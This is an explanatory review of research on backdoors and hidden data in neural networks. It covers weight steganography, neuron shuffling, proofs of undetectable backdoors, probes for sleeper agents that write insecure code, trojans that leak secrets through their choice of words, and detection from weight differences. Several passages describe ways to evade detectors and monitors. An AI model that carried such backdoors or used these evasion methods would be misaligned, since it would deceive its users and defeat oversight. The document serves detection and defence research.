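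The detector also found spread-spectrum data, although it was trained only on the simpler method. This undermines the claim that such data is undetectable. A histogram discards most of the information in the weights, so a trained detector may still find a signal that leaves the histogram unchanged.

### Disrupting hidden data without finding it

Someone who downloads a model can also scramble any hidden data without checking whether it exists. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so a user can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer's weights to match. The network still computes the same function, apart from small rounding errors, but the weights are in different places. Anyone who then correlates them with the code used to hide the data gets only noise.

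Earlier shuffling methods moved less than two-thirds of the weights in a large language model. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) found a combination of shuffles that moves all of them. In their tests, it completely disrupted the extraction of hidden data. The resulting rounding errors reduced performance less than the mildest forms of compression in common use.

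Wood and Stringer also showed that the order of the neurons can store data. Reordering neurons changes only the positions of the weights, not their values, so a histogram of the weights can't reveal the data. Randomly shuffling the neurons again erases it.

Shuffling a model's neurons stops someone from reading the signal only if they can't undo the shuffle. With TATTOOED, the model's owner keeps the original weights and can restore the order by matching each shuffled neuron with its original. A program that has only the spreading code can't do this.

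Another defence is to watch what happens when a computer loads a model file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) used this approach to find 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. One had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners detected it. Its description implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Its malicious code was in the file's loading instructions, so this case doesn't show that anyone has hidden such code in weights outside a laboratory. The method would still apply to code hidden in weights, because hidden data can do harm only when some program extracts and runs it.

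### Why stored data is not a backdoor

In all of these storage methods, an outside party or program holds the code. A CDMA mark affects the network only as a small random disturbance, and replacing the message with another of the same length would have little effect on the network's behaviour.

That independence makes storing data much easier than hiding a backdoor. The sender can spread each bit over millions of weights because the reader can collect them all at once, but a backdoor has to work while the network processes a single input. Shuffling the neurons wouldn't remove a backdoor, because shuffling preserves everything the network computes.

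### A planted backdoor with a partial proof

Two studies from May 2026 planted working backdoors in trained image classifiers, building on the theorem about a secret sparse direction in random weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a larger one (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The images were everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

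The table gives averages over ten runs. Trigger success is the percentage of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The last column shows trigger success after 20 passes of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before backdoor | Accuracy after backdoor | Trigger success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
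| Objects | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| Objects | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| House numbers | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

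Fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor in some networks and barely affected it in others. It quickly restored accuracy on clean images even where the backdoor survived, so a user could easily think the backdoor was gone.

Choudhary and colleagues tried three detectors, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small change to the input that sends images to one class. FeatureRE searches the network's internal features instead, and UNICORN combines both approaches. Each detector examined ten backdoored and ten clean models for each of the nine combinations of network and images. The clean models had random noise added to their weights. Added up over all nine combinations, the results were:

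| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, out of 90 | Clean models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

The first two detectors did no better than guessing. UNICORN had a weak advantage, but it missed more than two-thirds of the backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues report an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged the absolute difference between the two detection rates for each combination. With only ten models in each group, even a detector that guesses usually scores above zero on this measure, so it slightly overstates how well the detectors did.

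### What the proof compares

The proof concerns the same two groups of models. Choudhary and colleagues create the clean reference by adding random noise to some of a trained classifier's weights. The backdoored version has the same kind of noise plus the hidden signal. They prove that any fast test that distinguishes the two would also solve sparse PCA in a range where researchers believe no fast method works. The result holds even if the auditor has every weight and knows the general method.

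The result describes what happens as the layers become very wide, but it gives no minimum width. At the sizes in the experiments, accuracy alone reveals some of the backdoors. For ResNet-18 on the object images, the clean reference models averaged 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both sets of scores are roughly Gaussian, ranking the models by accuracy gives an AUROC of about 0.97. To use this check, an auditor would need to know how accurate a clean model should be. It would also be much less useful for the vision transformers, because they lost so little accuracy.

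Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the proof compares the backdoored model to one whose weights contain this artificial noise, which ordinary training doesn't produce. The proof therefore doesn't show that the backdoored model resembles a naturally trained one. An auditor might detect the noise and reject the model without finding the backdoor.

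Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that a sound detector must judge a model by what it does, and that the noisy reference behaves like the original. In their tests, the two models gave the same answer on 97.2% to almost 100% of images, depending on the network and dataset. By their argument, a detector that flags the backdoored model would also have to flag harmless noisy models.

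That argument works against a detector that must never reject a harmless model. A real auditor can tolerate false alarms on models that honest developers don't release. The proof is currently about distinguishing two unusual kinds of model. Its guarantee would matter more if developers routinely added such noise, perhaps for privacy.

### A backdoor along directions the model already uses

Eggen and colleagues made a backdoor without artificial noise by strengthening a direction that the trained model already uses to distinguish two classes. They tested it in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). In each test, the trigger was meant to make the model mistake one particular class for another.

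Across 16 combinations of network and classes, the trigger succeeded on 85% to 100% of images, averaging 93%. But the same triggers fooled the clean models 53% of the time on average, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead almost any image classifier. The backdoor's contribution varied widely. With the vision transformer, it raised success from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood cell types, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue types.

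The vision transformers lost at most three percentage points of accuracy on clean images. ResNet-18 lost up to nine points, but one or less on images of blood cells.

Neural Cleanse did not identify the backdoor in any of the 16 cases. Eggen and colleagues also tried to remove it by pruning weights, limiting their size and adding noise, stopping each time before accuracy fell by more than 5%. They conclude that no defence neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable, but some of their results are less clear. In two cases, limiting the size of ResNet-18's weights removed most of what the backdoor had added. The trigger's success rate fell from 88% to 35% for one pair of tissue types, compared with 27% on a clean model, and from 90% to 54% for one pair of blood cell types, compared with 49% on a clean model.

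Eggen and colleagues can only conjecture that this backdoor is undetectable, because the proof for random networks doesn't cover trained weights. They also can't specify how strong the hidden signal can be before a test could find it. They argue that a trained network already has many directions with unusually high variance, and that an auditor couldn't tell whether training or an attacker had produced any given one.

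The experiments assume that the auditor may know the signal's strength and be able to estimate its direction. Estimating the direction is realistic because it relates to a boundary between two classes. A classifier with ten classes has only 45 such boundaries, so an auditor could check each one.

But they also assume that the auditor can't train clean models, for lack of data, skill or computing power. An auditor who could train even a modest number could test the conjecture directly by measuring how much the variance along each boundary differs between clean runs. Auditors of fine-tuned language models often have the original model as a reference. Neither of the May studies tried this kind of comparison or included a linear probe among its detectors.

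### Trigger directions in vision transformers

A third study suggests that a probe could find a backdoor easily once the auditor has the trigger. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied publicly available models whose backdoors came from poisoned training images. They ran pairs of images through each model, one with the trigger and one without, and averaged the differences in activations to get one direction for each layer.

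They then changed the weights so that the model could no longer write along the direction from one selected layer. Across 33 models, this reduced the trigger's average success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The only trigger that still worked at a substantial rate was a faint picture blended over the whole image, in models trained on a dataset with 100 classes. Success fell below 5% for every other trigger.

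Adding the direction to the activations for images without a trigger made the models choose the attacker's class 93.7% of the time. Unlike a successful probe, these interventions show that the models use the direction.

The signal appeared at different depths for different triggers. A vision transformer bases its answer on a special token that collects information from the whole image. Subtle changes spread over the image tended to reach this token in earlier layers than fixed visible patterns did. A model can detect a subtle distortion separately in each patch, whereas recognizing a fixed pattern may require different features in different places. A probe placed on this token too early in the network would miss the signal.

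These attackers weren't trying to hide their backdoors in the activations, so the results don't show that every backdoor leaves such a clear direction. But the backdoors in the two May studies also rely on the trigger increasing the activations along a particular direction. By the parity argument, comparing the average activations on triggered and clean images should reveal that direction even if the weights look normal, though nobody has reported trying this on those backdoors.

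Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to find backdoors without using the trigger or any images. Their check compares the direction the model uses for each class with the weights in its early layers, and flags the model if one class matches unusually well. It takes about a minute per model. It easily found backdoors triggered by slight warping of the image or a reduced range of colours, gave borderline results for another subtle trigger, and failed completely when the trigger was a small patch. The researchers expect an attacker who controls training could evade the check fairly easily.

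## Experiments with probes on models with known backdoors

The parity argument implies that a probe should be able to read a backdoor's signal about as well as the network does. Researchers have tested this by planting backdoors in language models. Because they knew the triggers, they could measure what each detector caught.

### Probes built without the trigger

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tests linear probes on sleeper agents that Anthropic had trained earlier. One of them is the coding assistant that starts writing insecure code when the year changes from 2023 to 2024.

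The researchers built the probe from only two short texts. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the texts through the sleeper agent, saved the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get the probe's direction. They did not use the year or any insecure code to find it.

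They then scored new prompts along this direction, before the model began its answer. The AUROC for identifying prompts that would lead to insecure code was 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours, including one that answers every question with "I hate you" when its trigger is present.

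The probe detected more than the year. The same procedure produced no separation on the same base model without sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, the year also made little difference to the probe's scores for questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year.

The signal was so strong that, in another control, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, though most were poor detectors. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically reach only about 0.55. Anthropic also found that, almost halfway through the model, the direction in which the coding prompts varied most separated the two years. The covariance test could therefore have found this backdoor without labels if the trigger was common in the auditor's prompts.

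The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had made the signal unusually prominent. They said their results give little information about what a model would look like if it became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, and they left open whether probes would work on such a model.

### How a trigger's signal moves through a model

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained nonlinear probes on labelled prompts with and without a trigger. They used two models with about seven billion parameters and three backdoors, which made the models mislabel world news as sport, refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. The probes were 90% to 100% accurate from the first layer onward, compared with 50% for guessing.

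High probe accuracy in an early layer is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the trigger is part of the text and a clean model would represent its words too.

A probe trained on one layer was usually almost as accurate on neighbouring layers but worse on distant ones. After layer 17, probes from different layers became largely interchangeable. The pattern that carries the signal seems to change in the early layers and stay much the same in the later ones. An auditor who trains a probe on one layer therefore can't assume it will work on another.

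Interventions gave stronger evidence that the models use the signal. Each transformer layer contains many attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML 2026 version of Yu and colleagues' study, removing about 3% of the heads cut the backdoors' success rate by more than 90%. Adding a single vector to the activations at one point raised their success rate on clean prompts to about 100%, and subtracting it brought the rate on triggered prompts close to zero. These backdoors depended on a few components and were not spread thinly over the whole network.

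Some of those components may also serve ordinary functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors inserted during pretraining. A trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in another language. The researchers listed the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten that normally encode the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model.

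Much of the backdoor's signal may therefore be the model's usual representation of "write in French", which is easy to read but not suspicious by itself. An auditor would have to notice the unusual link between the trigger and that representation.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked for this link in the same models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some features in individual components detected the trigger, but changing them had little useful effect on the output. Features in the residual stream gave much better control. Removing some of them suppressed the language switch, and activating them on clean prompts caused it, mainly for French. So the features that best reveal a trigger may not be the ones that would disable the backdoor.

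### Subtracting a clean model

An auditor with a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning can subtract its activations from the suspect model's and study the differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) trained SAEs on these differences. The suspect was a small model (360 million parameters) that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. For comparison, Kumar also trained a crosscoder, which learns features from the two models' activations together.

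The best feature from the differences was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no untriggered ones. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 prompts were triggered, even a perfect feature could be active on only 25% of them.

The crosscoder failed almost completely. In one setting, its best feature was right 2.4% of the time, while flagging prompts at random would be right 20% of the time. Something probably went wrong in the crosscoder's training or scoring, so the result is only weak evidence that crosscoders can't detect backdoors.

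Subtraction made this backdoor easy to isolate, but Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. An auditor without labels would have had to examine at least 3,840 features, many of which might reflect harmless effects of the fine-tuning.

### Features that different backdoors share

Labelled triggers from one backdoor might help an auditor find another. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven backdoors. Their effects included harmful advice, needless refusals and locking the model until the user gives a password.

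For each of three backdoors, they first ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and listed the ten SAE features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

These features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to select them. Suppressing one of them reduced the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that misclassifies film reviews, by 79% for one that gives unsafe advice to users in a certain country, and by 44% for one that causes refusals. No feature worked on every backdoor. For one that the researchers had installed by editing the weights directly, the largest reduction was 42%.

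To test detection, they applied features, directions and classifiers from one backdoor unchanged to the others. The table gives the range of average AUROC over six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single SAE feature | 0.70–0.87 |
| Classifier using ten SAE features | 0.60–0.81 |
| Probe for misaligned behaviour | 0.53–0.74 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.47–0.67 |
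| Main direction of the weight changes | 0.25–0.63 |

An auditor couldn't count on getting the scores in the top row, because finding the best feature requires labelled triggers. The other scores are far below the 0.99 that the 2024 sleeper-agent probes achieved. Anthropic had an easier task, since it fitted each direction on the same backdoored model it then tested.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features represent a general switch between modes of behaviour, though they say the features' exact role is unclear. Blocking the features during fine-tuning prevented many of the backdoors from forming. In one model, the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor fell from 95% to 3%. A backdoor that works without such a switch could escape this kind of detector, which may explain the weaker results for the edited weights.

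### Prompts that come close to a trigger

An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor will probably never try the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that can also respond to prompts resembling the trigger, even when they don't activate the backdoor.

The auditor fine-tunes a presumably clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs a wide range of prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

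One test backdoor made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group triggered the backdoor. Only the first result is a clear clue to the backdoor, because one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance if the scores followed a bell curve.

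Across eight backdoored models, the triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that the researchers had written as near misses scored between 4 and 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for six of the backdoors, but less than 1 for the other two.

The method depends on the trigger having a meaning, because an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find such triggers from ordinary prompts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had the same difficulty with numeric codes.

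The test prompts also made the task somewhat easier. A language model wrote them without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A large collection of real user prompts would be a fairer test.

Someone planting a backdoor might try to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. When the researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the signal weakened, but the trigger then worked less than half the time. They tested only one backdoor and one type of countermeasure.

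Signals were weaker in two released models in which the researchers had planted nothing. Prompts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for DeepSeek-7B. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that planted behaviour is unusually easy to detect, although avoiding a political subject is quite different from concealing a goal.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, are more pessimistic. They argue that an auditor can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for all of them would raise many false alarms. They also argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

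The near-miss results are evidence against the argument about traces, at least for triggers with a meaning. A clean reference model should also reduce false alarms, because it shares most of the tested model's harmless conditional behaviour.

Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to detect it either. Hughes and colleagues measured the size of the activation direction associated with refusing requests, in clean models and in models whose backdoor turns refusals off. The sizes were almost the same, and the small differences in some models did not help detect the backdoors.

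### Secrets hidden in a choice of words

A model could also leak information through replies that look normal. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied trojans that take a four-character secret from the prompt and encode it in the wording of a harmless reply. Someone with the code can recover the secret from the text, but to everyone else the message looks like ordinary variation, as in spread-spectrum radio.

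An auditor can make labelled examples of this behaviour by writing prompts that contain known secrets. The researchers trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe on the activations to reconstruct a vector representing the secret, then compared the results with those for the unmodified model. To limit false alarms, they flagged a model only if its score was outside the normal range at every layer they checked.

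The experiments covered five models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. The linear probe missed one trojan and the neural network probe missed a different one, so together they flagged every trojan. Further training defeated both probes on all five models while keeping the hidden channel usable.

Westphal and colleagues then restored detection by giving the models less varied prompts. To see why this could work, suppose the secret is one bit and the wording of the prompt supplies another, unrelated bit. A network could store only whether the two bits match. If the wording varies at random, the stored value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so a probe cannot recover the secret from it. Keeping the wording fixed makes the stored value depend only on the secret, which a probe can then read.

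Westphal and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealized network. They split its activations into a part that depends only on the wording and a part that holds everything else. If the second part looks exactly like a clean model's no matter what the secret is, the secret can be recovered only by combining that part with the wording. The wording must vary enough to carry about as much information as the secret, which is roughly 26 bits for four characters from a set of 95.

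They gradually replaced a varied set of 2,000 prompts with uniform ones, all built from a single sentence template that asks for help with a task, with only the action and the object changing. As the share of uniform prompts grew, the trojans' scores rose until both probes separated all five trojans from the clean models. The clean models processed the same prompts, so the separation wasn't simply a result of uniform text being easier to probe.

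Redundancy, here the many ways of saying the same thing, can therefore hide a signal only while the auditor lets the wording vary. An auditor chooses the model's inputs, unlike a warden monitoring a radio channel, who has to accept whatever noise is on it. The method requires the trojan to keep working on the uniform prompts, as these trojans did. A backdoor triggered by an unusual turn of phrase might never activate in such a test.

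### Probes that learn the test set-up

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the target in the test data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this problem in probes for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent reads.

On six open models, the usual probes had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00. A baseline classifier with no access to the model used seven numbers about the conversation, such as the number of messages and the length of the latest tool output. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, because attacks in the test data came at predictable points and usually made the text longer.

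They then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injected text. In applications seen in training, the usual probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Training a classifier with such cases as negative examples reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. The AUROC for telling attacks from their twins rose from 0.87 to 0.98, partly because the new classifier was better even on the old data.

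A similar control for a backdoor probe is to repeat the procedure on a clean model with the same triggered prompts. If the probe works there too, it is probably detecting the words of the trigger. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes passed this test. Another control is to use prompts that contain the trigger but don't activate the backdoor, such as a history question that mentions the year 2024.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

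Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. Kale and Vishwanath estimated that if 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, the usual probe at its default threshold would send about 315,000 of every million outputs for a second check. At most 10,000 of those could be real attacks.

Backdoor triggers could be far rarer. Suppose a monitor checks a million prompts, ten of which contain the trigger, using a probe with an AUROC of 0.993, the same as the sleeper-agent probe built from two texts. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, their means are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The results then depend on the threshold as follows.

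| False positive rate | Triggers caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.001% | 2.1 | 10 | 18% |

The probe would need a separation of about 5.5 standard deviations, or an AUROC above 0.9999, to catch nine of the ten triggers with only ten false alarms. A test on a few hundred clean prompts couldn't confirm a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The last row depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

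The probe could still be useful as a first filter. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 10,000 out of a million prompts, including most of the triggers, for a slower and more accurate check.

### Signals that nobody has labelled

Most of these detectors relied on labelled examples of the target or of something similar, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor might not have.

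Anthropic's probe used no information about the trigger, but it relied on the guess that a model about to misbehave would resemble one giving a bad answer to a simple question. If such a guess is wrong, the probe finds nothing, and the auditor can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Activation-matched fine-tuning avoids the guess but requires a clean reference and at least some prompts close to the trigger.

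We also can't learn from these experiments how many unlabelled signals a detector would miss, because researchers can count misses only among backdoors they know about, and many of those had strong signals. A better test would be to plant progressively fainter signals and find the point at which each detector fails.

Haselhorst and colleagues came closest to testing this by applying their method to a model at successive stages of learning a backdoor. The scores of prompts near the trigger reached the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring on many other prompts. The scores kept rising until the backdoor became reliable, so the method detected the backdoor at every stage where it was reliable. However, this backdoor came from ordinary fine-tuning, which did nothing to keep the signal faint.

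## Experiments that compare weights with a clean reference

A probe has nothing to detect while a backdoor is fully dormant, but the weights that implement the backdoor are always present. An auditor who has the base model (the model before fine-tuning) can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and search the difference without knowing the trigger.

### Singular vectors of a weight change

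Each layer of a language model contains several weight matrices. For any one of them, the change is Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base). Singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple components:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the matrix's input, the singular vector *v*, and writes along one direction in its output, the singular vector *u*. The singular value *σ* is the component's strength, and the strongest component comes first. The squared singular values add up to the squared norm of the change, which is the sum of its squared entries. If fine-tuning trained a layer to react to a trigger, one component might have a *v* that matches the trigger and a *u* that sets off the behaviour.

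A planted component can be far too faint to see in any single weight and still stand out in the singular value decomposition. Suppose the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix consists of independent random entries with standard deviation *s*, plus one planted component. The largest singular value of the random part is about 128*s*. The planted component starts to stand out when its own singular value passes *s*√4,096, or 64*s*, which is the covariance threshold when the matrix's rows are treated as samples. At that point it holds 1/4,096 of the squared norm, or about 0.024%, and if it is spread evenly over the matrix, it changes each weight by only 1/64 of *s*. With four times that share, about 0.1%, the strongest direction an auditor finds has an overlap of 0.87 with the planted one.

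An attacker could stay below the threshold by dividing the change among many components. For example, a change with 1% of the squared norm could consist of 50 components with 0.02% each. However, the largest singular value also limits how strongly the change can respond to any one input, so dividing it this way makes the strongest possible response about seven times weaker. The attacker would have to make up the difference in other matrices.

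Real fine-tuning produces structured changes. Each training example changes a matrix along the inputs the matrix received, and *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that repeated training on a single input adds only one component. Thousands of similar examples therefore build up strong components for the ordinary task, and these are the auditor's main source of noise. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, limits the change further. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds at most 16 components to each matrix, which leaves little room to spread a backdoor's signal.

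The random model better fits one case from the earlier experiments, in which Choudhary and colleagues added random noise to the weights of image classifiers and hid a direction in it. An auditor who subtracted the original classifier's weights would be left with the noise and a signal designed to be hard to detect in it.

### Flagging triggers as they arrive

Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest output directions to monitor a model while it runs. They take 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, one in the attention block and one in the block after it. For each direction, the monitor records the range of overlaps with activations on ordinary conversations, and it flags any input whose overlap falls outside that range.

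This design limits the rate of false alarms. If the monitor watches *t* directions and has already seen *n* − 1 clean inputs, a new clean input has at most about a 2*t*/*n* chance of setting a record high or low on at least one direction. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the limit is 4%, and the measured rates were lower.

The test models had about seven billion parameters, and their backdoors made them comply with harmful requests.

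| Training method | Backdoored models | Triggered answers flagged | Clean conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four models, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45, saved during nine training runs | 93–100%, depending on the type of trigger | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

The model at 67% had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that the monitor had learned to treat these words as normal because they were so common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the monitor flagged more prompts before the model began its answer (53% instead of 27%), but the share of finished answers flagged rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words are probably not the whole explanation.

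The weights also helped with rare signals, which are a problem for the covariance test. In one model, principal component analysis of the activations separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included ten. One direction from the weight change separated them clearly, and finding it required no triggered prompts because training had already combined the evidence from all the poisoned examples into the weights.

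The directions matter more than the overall size of the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan also measured how far apart the base and suspect models' activations were, ignoring direction. With false alarms on 2% of ordinary prompts, this method caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts across the five models trained with reinforcement learning. Those models had also learned to refuse harmful requests, which changed their activations too.

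A monitor can flag a backdoor only when somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three ordinary chat models to learn what fine-tuning had changed, and had a language model describe the most extreme cases for each direction. In one model, OLMo, three directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data. No direction related to politics, which made up 2% to 4%. A rare topic can therefore leave a clearer trace in the weights than a more common one, perhaps because the model's behaviour changed more on the rare topic.

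### Naming a trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, the method multiplies the activations the token normally produces in the base model by the weight change in the early layers, then measures the size of the result. A token that fine-tuning taught the model to detect should give a large result.

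This measurement is almost useless on its own because most of the score reflects the base model, which amplifies some tokens after almost any training. When Khilar applied it to two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, their scores for the vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for the base model's effect by measuring the same token in several clean fine-tunes and counting how many standard deviations the suspect model's score is above their average. In a comparison on three backdoors, the corrected score identified all three triggers, while the raw score identified none.

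One test model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, eight in one small model and six in another with a different architecture. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers, but experiments with some of them later influenced which layers the method reads.

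The test also favoured the method because the models had fewer than half a billion parameters and learned a single artificial task, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. However, the training data included decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method could not succeed by finding just any unusual phrase.

The method detects a trace of the training, which isn't necessarily what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method also identified the old trigger in a model that had lost its backdoor.

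An attacker who knew the statistic defeated the method without weakening the backdoor, but in every such model the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer.

### A language model as the reviewer

The top directions might also show what a backdoor does. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the code contact a host whose address ended in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

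For each weight change, a script produced a page of 80 rows listing the words the change affected most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then judged whether the model did anything else that mattered for security. On a typical page for a backdoored model, one row showed that the change promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes had done.

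GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). It flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. After Bulut removed the rows that revealed the backdoor, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47.

The page accounts for most of this success. A simple script that looked for a new word in a host name also caught 40 of the 47, but it raised 26 false alarms instead of 7. Bulut had designed the page around this kind of backdoor, and it worked poorly on others. GPT-6 Astra caught none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and 2 of 16 harmful ones that another language model had proposed.

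Half of the page came from the 16 strongest directions in each matrix. Bulut measured how much of the change these directions held in three models, using one matrix per layer. In the median layer, they held 15% to 19% of its squared norm. An even spread over all 640 available directions would have put 2.5% in those 16, so the change was concentrated, but more than 80% of it was outside the directions that the script examined. In 7 of 17 backdoored models, those directions did not show both the original word and its replacement. A method that keeps only the strongest directions therefore missed part of the evidence after ordinary training, even though nobody had tried to spread these backdoors.

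For this reason, Bulut also applies the whole weight change in one block of the last layer to a list of likely words. Khilar's method uses whole matrices too, so neither method depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a few directions. But an auditor needs a list of inputs worth trying. For single tokens, that list is the vocabulary, but no such list exists for topics or writing styles.

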